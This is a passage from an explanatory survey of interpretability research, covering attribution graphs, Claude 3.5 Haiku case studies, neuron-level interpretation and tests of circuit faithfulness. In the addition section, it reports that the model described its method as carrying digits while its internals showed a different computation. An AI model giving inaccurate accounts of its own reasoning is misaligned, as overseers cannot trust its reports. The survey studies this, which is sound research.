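Next, a researcher labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, then groups features that play the same role. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its features respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so the researcher treats the three features as one. The team also tried to group features automatically, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

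The graph is still a hypothesis, because the substitute might reach the same output in a different way from the original model. To test it, the team suppresses a group of features in the original model (often by setting them to the negative of their usual value) or injects another group, then checks whether the effects match the graph.

These checks are fairly coarse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) usually change several features at once, keep the attention patterns fixed, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. They point out that the way the intervention works guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

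Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. Across pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. They then made the same change in the substitute and in the original model. One layer later, the two responses were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with every further layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

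### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

On one path in the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote a "say Austin" group that makes the model output "Austin". On another, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". A shortcut also leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas".

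The researchers then suppressed these groups in the model itself, and the effects fit the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" almost unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that were not capitals.

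A more convincing test replaced the middle step. The team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with "California" features and "Sacramento" as the answer. Then, on the Dallas prompt, it suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer came only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have worked.

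Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but some needed a stronger injection. The experiment therefore shows that the Texas step can decide the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through that step and how much through the shortcut.

The finding also holds without transcoder features. Arora and colleagues repeated the city–state–capital task using plain MLP neurons and found small sets of neurons that handle single steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Changing them also changed the answer.

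### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model produces one word at a time, they expected it to write the line freely and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

In the graph for "rabbit", much of the important activity was at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead wrote a transition that suited "habit".

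The team then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word 70% of the time, and the rest of the line usually led up to that word. For example, a poem that opened with moonlight continued with a meadow's "verdant green".

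The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

Another set of prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the relevant features were the same in all three languages. The team replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and the model then gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. However, the team had to inject the new features at about six times their normal strength, which took the model well outside its usual range.

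### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way people learn at school, which is to add the last digits, carry the one and then add the tens. Some of its features estimate the size of the sum by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get somewhere near 92. Others work out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

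Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs a table as a separate step. Before the threshold, the input to a feature is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Writing g(a, b) for this input, we always have

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But it would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums add up the same contributions from the digits, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold. The model therefore can't recognise a sum in one step. It first needs features for particular combinations of digits, which later features can group by their sum.

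When the team suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be separate, though the experiment doesn't support such exact predictions.

The model also uses the table outside arithmetic exercises. The same feature is active when the model has to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which involves adding the last digits 9 and 6. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

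Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so the explanation did not accurately describe the model's computation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from the many descriptions of the school method in its training text, and learned to add in a different way.

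Arithmetic features are unusually easy to check, because researchers can test each one on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues initially mislabelled several of them when they had only example texts to go by. For instance, they thought a feature representing "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". Nobody can catch such mistakes in features related to refusing a request by testing every possible input.

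### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from this quarter. They say that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues add that a graph takes considerable time and effort to understand.

Some failures come from the error terms, which have no inputs in the graph and can't be interpreted. In one test, the team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a problem for safety work, which often deals with unusual inputs like this.

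Other failures come from freezing attention. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that an induction head found it by attending to the word that had followed "Aunt". The older head-by-head methods explain this case better. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because it attended to option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

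The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones may matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed when a question is about somebody well known. To understand why the model makes something up, a researcher needs to know why these features were off. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires researchers to already suspect what to look for.

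Finally, each graph covers a single prompt. Researchers could in principle read the connections between features straight from the weights, which are the same for every text, but many of the largest connections link features that are never active together and so have no effect. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together gives more sensible links, but it handles suppression badly. The approach worked well for addition, where the team could look only at features that respond to small sums.

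### Open tools and the attention problem

For the first two months, people outside Anthropic could look at the published graphs but had no ready-made tool for making their own. In May 2025 Anthropic released a free library, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), along with a website run by Neuronpedia. Anyone can now draw a graph for their own prompt, label its features, change their values and see the effect on the output. The library initially supported two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

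Tracing attention is harder. Ameisen and colleagues outlined how it could work. A head's attention to an earlier position depends on the dot product of a query and a key:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that looks, x_k is the residual stream at the position it looks at, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If we write each vector as a sum of features, with activities a and b and directions d and e, the score splits into pairs:

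score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ W eⱼ)

Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. A feature for "the previous word was Aunt" might pair with one for "the current word is Aunt". But with a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single score, and the computation may be spread across several heads.

For the question about the war, the researchers did part of this by hand. They found three features that respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions and confirmed through interventions that these features matter. Their account of how the model attends to the marked option remained partly a guess. Barez and colleagues also cover methods that instead train models to have sparse attention from the start.

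### The case for going back to neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and the result never reproduces the model exactly. Plain neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error, and Ameisen and colleagues note that one can build the same kind of graph from them. They chose transcoder features because neurons did worse in their tests. They zeroed weakly active neurons to make the rest easier to interpret, but on general text both kinds of transcoder gave much better reconstructions at the same level of interpretability.

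Arora and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about neurons, finding them as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. But they used a different test, which measured how few units it takes to control the model's behaviour on a particular task. Neurons could do well on that test and still be a poor way to summarise everything a layer does.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) takes up the three usual objections to using neurons to interpret models: one neuron responds to unrelated inputs, representations change from layer to layer, and the model spreads a fact over many neurons. Their main idea is to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of only at what activates it.

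One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards "John" on two seemingly unrelated questions. One is about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and the other is about the fourth Gospel, which tradition attributes to John. An automatic description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, had missed this connection.

The sign of the activation also matters. In Llama and many other current models, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, passes one through a function that acts as a gate, and multiplies the two. When the gate is open, the result can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its vector w or subtract it. The "John" neuron subtracts w, so someone who looked only at w would conclude that the neuron has the opposite effect.

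Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept in recipes and an unrelated one in legal texts, because such a neuron never adds both at once. The finding may be good enough for tracing a single prompt, but it isn't enough to support a dictionary that gives each neuron one permanent meaning.

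To answer the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. On the third, they agree that facts are spread out and that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. However, the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

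The post contributed to an argument that began a month earlier, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. A well-known neuron in an image model responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata thinks the neuron responds to pointed shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that close to 90% of these sides in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job.

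Others found this too generous. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that explaining each neuron would give a complete picture, since neurons may do something in combination that none of them reveals alone, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing that figure with the new 90%, because the two came from different tests.

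In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. In a fairly easy test, another model used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate it from random text, with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the team removed the neuron and used the description to simulate its strong activations word by word. This repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible simulation could have. If results like these hold up, programs could take over much of the labelling that people do by hand in attribution graphs.

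Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, so the remaining 7.8% comes to 320 neurons per layer. inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this result came from a single model and that the test excluded one block that is always active.

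The post applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model must keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it must still keep about twenty times as many as the smallest. A graph for a larger model could therefore have far more nodes to read, even if every neuron had a clear label.

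## Testing whether an explanation is right

Circuits, attribution graphs and neuron descriptions are hypotheses about what a model computes, and they can be plausible but wrong. Researchers usually test them by intervening on the model and comparing the result with what the hypothesis predicts. But the outcome of a test depends on the details of the intervention, and several incompatible explanations can pass the same test.

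### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect-object circuit by three criteria, which later work has widely adopted. F is performance on the task, such as the average logit difference. M is the full model, and C is the circuit running with everything outside it ablated. K is any group of parts in the circuit, and \ means "without".

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model, so this difference should be small:

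|F(M) − F(C)|

It is complete if the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same parts. For every K, this difference should be small:

|F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)|

It is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. For every part v, there should be some K (not containing v) for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))|

Suppose that either of two heads, a and b, can produce a logit difference of 4 on its own, and that the two together also produce 4. A circuit with only head a is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because if we remove a from both the circuit and the model, the circuit drops to 0 while b keeps the model at 4. The circuit with both heads is complete. It is also minimal, because removing b after a lowers the result from 4 to 0, even though removing b alone changes nothing.

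Completeness is hard to check fully because the number of possible groups of parts doubles with each part added to the circuit. A circuit of 26 attention heads has about 67 million groups, so researchers can test only some of them.

### One circuit, several scores

Faithfulness is often given as a percentage:

faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (model's logit difference)

This percentage depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4, with 3 coming from the circuit and 1 from a head outside it. That head contributes 2 on average across other prompts, and −1 on one altered prompt.

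| Replacement for the outside head | Its contribution | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Average over other prompts | 2 | 5 | 125% |
| Value from the altered prompt | −1 | 2 | 50% |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in real circuits. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same procedure. They also re-scored the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Replacing activations with values from altered prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole heads. Scores were higher when they ablated single connections instead of whole heads, and lower when they ablated at every word position instead of particular ones.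 The version closest to the original hypothesis, which specified particular connections at particular positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's, or divide for each prompt and then average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the first method gives 100%. The second gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original 87% came from the first method. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. When Miller and colleagues scored each prompt separately, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

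The choice of ablation can also change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers that a compiler built from known programs. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". A connection from its input to its attention head supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. The circuit has to include this connection if ablation means setting it to zero, which destroys the information, but not if ablation means replacing its value with one from another text, which changes nothing.

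An earlier study judged three automatic search methods against a reference circuit for zero ablation, although the methods themselves ablated with values from other texts. The methods seemed to miss some of the connections. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods found the correct circuit.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits those who only want to know how the model chooses between the names. Benchmarks can make comparisons fair by using one procedure for every method, but someone still has to choose that procedure. Barez and colleagues also mention a newer faithfulness score that always lies between 0 and 1. This avoids the absurd percentages, but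 the score can still vary with the replacement value.

### Swapping the steps of an algorithm

Faithfulness measures whether a set of parts can perform a task, but a researcher can still be wrong about how those parts do it. An interchange intervention tests that explanation. Suppose a researcher claims that a network adds three numbers by adding two of them, storing the sum in a group of neurons N, and then adding the third.

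1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and save the activations of N, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrite N with the saved activations.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

If N actually held only the second number, the output would be 1 + 5 + 3 = 9, and the explanation would fail. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

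IIA = (swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (swaps tested)

The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction. A simple algorithm correctly describes a network if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network's activations. The Texas–California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the same logic for a single step.

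A related test, causal scrubbing, makes swaps that should have no effect if the explanation is right. The inputs 4, 5, 6 and 2, 7, 1 both give 9 after the first step, so exchanging the activations of N between them shouldn't change either output.

Nobody knows in advance which activations in a language model correspond to a variable. One method, Distributed Alignment Search, uses training to find a combination of neurons that makes the swaps work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount a dispute over such results in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention may activate pathways dormant in normal use, so a successful swap can misrepresent how the model usually works. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. Both can be right, because an intervention can control a behaviour without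 using the mechanism that normally produces it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether these criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" is true. The network was small enough for the team to search it exhaustively.

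They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own and found 85. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. One neuron can allow more than one reading, as these invented activations show:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Read as 1 if above 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OR |
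| Read as 1 if above 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |

The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 each. The team also worked in the other direction, searching for neurons that matched the steps of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with an IIA of 1, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

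As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Preferring the simplest explanations didn't narrow them to one either.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. This suggests that XOR has so many explanations partly because it is a simple task. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which might rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to larger models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there needs to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers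 alone.

When two algorithms both have an IIA of 1, the choice between them may not matter much for steering. Swaps based on either one produce the predicted output on the tested inputs, so a person who wants only that effect can use either. The choice becomes important on inputs outside the test, where the two algorithms may predict different outputs.

### Readable features in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a useful check on methods meant to find what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in passages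 were the ones that activate the feature.

In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. As a control, the team gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the random copies scored well partly because a word normally has the same starting vector wherever it appears. Even in a random network, an autoencoder can then find a feature that responds to that word and is easy to describe.

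In the trained models, however, features became less tied to single words in later layers, while in the random copies they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, in addition to how well descriptions fit them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from them. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these versions came close to fully trained autoencoders:

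| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of describing features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precise edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the limited-movement version is less random than it sounds, because its decoder can still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated concept. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

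A second experiment avoids this complication by using artificial data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, combined about 20 of them in each example, and trained four types of autoencoder on the data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. When all features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

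Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features, and a readable description doesn't show that the model learned the feature it describes. The problem extends beyond autoencoders. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several kinds of method, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They call for testing explanations against explicit alternatives, as a statistician would.

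### What a causal claim needs to state

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many disappointing results come from using evidence for one kind of claim to support another. They distinguish three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
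| Association | Can a probe predict refusal from these activations? | Information about refusal is present here |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | This change works under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a particular change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this case |

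To answer the third question, a researcher can rerun the model on the same prompt with one activation changed, but must decide what else to hold fixed. In GPT-2 small, for example, the effect of patching the name movers depends on whether later heads can compensate. Both measurements are correct, but only the one that holds later heads fixed excludes their compensation.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what they measured, which interventions the claim covers, which alternative explanations their evidence can't rule out, and when the result should carry over to other inputs. For example, a researcher might replace the claim to have found "the refusal mechanism" with a report that adding a certain vector at layer 12 raised the refusal rate on 500 harmful requests, and that other vectors might do the same.

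Some researchers favour a more practical standard. They choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal and keep whatever methods work on that task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal, and that expecting it to do so also requires assumptions about the model's internals. Their example is probes built on autoencoder features, which worked on familiar data but failed on a different kind of data.

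Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 label 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often wording goes beyond the evidence. In 53.5% of the usable cases, the wording could suggest a stronger claim than the method supports. Excluding conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowered this to 47.0%. Other language models repeated the labelling with only moderate agreement. The labelling rules were also strict. They treated "encodes" as one of the strongest claims, although many researchers use it to mean only that information is present. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the papers' findings are untrustworthy.

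In another paper entitled *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions that would justify a causal conclusion. They found no section devoted to these assumptions in a first audit of 10 papers or in a second of 30, which two people coded. Papers can state their assumptions elsewhere, but Lin and Liu also found that papers commonly used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal conclusion without saying what would have to be true for the score to justify it. They propose that authors list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

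### A common set of tests

Barez and colleagues combine many of these checks in a framework with five dimensions:

| Dimension | What to check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the parts' importance scores match the measured effects of intervening on them |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers, for example on what share of prompts |
| Stability | Whether the result survives different random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
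| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict the model or fix its errors |

"Completeness" has a different meaning here from the one Wang and colleagues gave it. Three formulas measure causal validity:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts) / (performance of the full model)

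sufficiency = (performance with only the parts) / (performance of the full model)

specificity = (effect on the target behaviour) / (sum of effects on the target and control behaviours)

The indirect-object circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87, but its three name-mover heads have a necessity of only 0.05 because backup heads replace them. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such redundancy often makes strict necessity hard to establish. Specificity depends on the choice of control behaviours. If an intervention has an effect of 2 on the target and 1 on each of two controls, its specificity is 0.5. Adding two more controls, each also affected by 1, lowers it to 0.33, so specificity scores are comparable only between studies that use the same controls.

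Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the chosen parts of the model with random sets of the same size and reporting failures as well as successes. They concede that the full set of tests could require too many resources for large studies and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Predicting behaviour on new prompts

The framework includes a direct test of whether an explanation improves prediction. People try to predict what a model will do on prompts they haven't seen, some with the explanation and some without:

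explanation utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

If people are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the explanation's utility is 0.06. Barez and colleagues describe this test but don't report scores from it. It is unclear how often anyone has tried it on an explanation of a language model's internals. Most of the measures above assess something else. Even tests of feature descriptions on new text mainly check when a feature is active, not what the model then does.

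The evidence therefore consists mostly of individual predictions, with mixed results. The accounts of the indirect-object circuit, the six neurons behind "an" and Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition each led to some correct predictions and some wrong ones.

These experiments didn't measure how well people could have predicted the results without the explanation. Joshi and colleagues write in the conference version of their *Position* that predictions of behaviour on unseen examples are "often unverifiable in current studies". They also cite poor results on new inputs, including edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when somebody rephrased the question.

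## How far the internals can be read like source code

Programmers routinely predict what a program will do on inputs nobody has tried, because they can read its source code. Many researchers hope to read a language model the same way. Take a program that completes Python code, where a string that opens with a double quote must also end with one. Its author might write:

```
opening_quote = find_last_quote(text)
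write(opening_quote)
```

The name `opening_quote` indicates what the variable holds. The search for the quote has its own function, which a programmer can test separately. Comments, tests and the change history document what the author intended, so a reader can tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. A programmer can also predict the effects of an edit. For example, deleting the second line will leave strings open without affecting the rest of the program.

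Unlike source code, a newly trained language model has numbers in place of names, and no one decided what each part should do.

### The comparison with a compiled program

Programmers sometimes have to manage without source code too. A compiler translates the source into a binary, a long list of numerical instructions for the processor, and usually drops the variable names and comments. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work back to something readable. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines mechanistic interpretability by analogy with this work. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, sets out the analogy in detail:

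| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture, such as the transformer |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

Olah argues that nobody can understand a model by listing its responses, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. An operating system also accepts far too many inputs to list, but reverse engineers can often make sense of one eventually, because its binary is a finite description of everything it does. A model's weights are also a finite description of everything the model does.

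To use that description, a reader has to know what the variables stand for. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. A weight connects two activations, so a reader likewise has to know what the activations represent to interpret the weight. Olah therefore thinks finding neurons or features with a clear meaning is arguably the field's central task.

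The analogy is weakest when it compares neurons to a computer's memory, as Olah partly concedes. Most bytes in memory hold one thing at a time, because that suits both programmers and processors, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A researcher therefore has to separate the variables before naming any of them.

A reverse engineer working on a binary is trying to recover something close to the source code a person wrote. Training produces a language model's weights directly, so there is no original code to recover and no record of intent. If two incompatible explanations both fit a network, as often happens in small ones, researchers can't choose between them by checking what a programmer intended.

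Edits to a model are also less predictable than edits to source code. A programmer who deletes a function expects every call to it to fail. When researchers removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, other heads copied the name instead, and the output barely changed.

### Source code does not settle behaviour either

Even reading real source code isn't always enough to predict what a program will do. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that publishing the code of an automated decision system is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding it to account. A reader can't tell from a line such as `if score > threshold: approve()` who will get a loan without knowing the threshold and how the program computes the score. The result can also depend on random numbers or on the environment the program runs in. And computer scientists have proved that no procedure can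 determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way.

Kroll and colleagues recommended designing automated decision systems to produce evidence as they run, such as a cryptographic proof that they applied the announced rule to a particular case. This standard is useful for language models too. The code that runs a model like Llama is only a few hundred lines long and reveals almost nothing about what the model will write, because the behaviour depends on the weights. Even if someone translated the weights into readable code, people would still need to test it.

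### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Researchers can check whether their methods for studying unknown systems give the right answer by trying them on a chip that engineers already understand. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in several early home computers, as it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the simulation with standard methods from brain research.

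In one experiment, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the other two. A transistor does a small general job, such as helping to add two binary digits, and is not specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that they had found "Donkey Kong transistors". The other methods also found patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip is organised.

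The experiment closely resembles ablation in a language model, and it is a reason not to name a part after the task that fails without it. But interpretability researchers also have more specific tests, such as interchange interventions.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Source code for addition would contain one procedure that works for all numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a procedure in several language models, including Llama-3-8B, but found a collection of simple rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics". Single MLP neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as an answer in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and raise the logits of answers that fit the pattern.

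Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38, and that each of these invented rules adds 2 to the logit of every answer it favours:

| Rule | 75 | 84 | 85 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 80 and 89 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The answer ends in 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The answer is between 82 and 98 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

No single rule produces 85, but together the rules favour it over the other answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of two separate paths to add 36 and 59 is consistent with this.

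People can read rules like these, and plenty of human-written software, such as programs for calculating tax, also consists of many special cases. But it is hard to know when the list of rules is complete. Someone who has read 50 partial rules has to check which of them apply before they can tell whether the model will get the next sum right, whereas someone who understands how to carry digits can be confident about sums they have never tried. There is also no single line to correct when the model makes a mistake.

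### Whether a huge model has a short description

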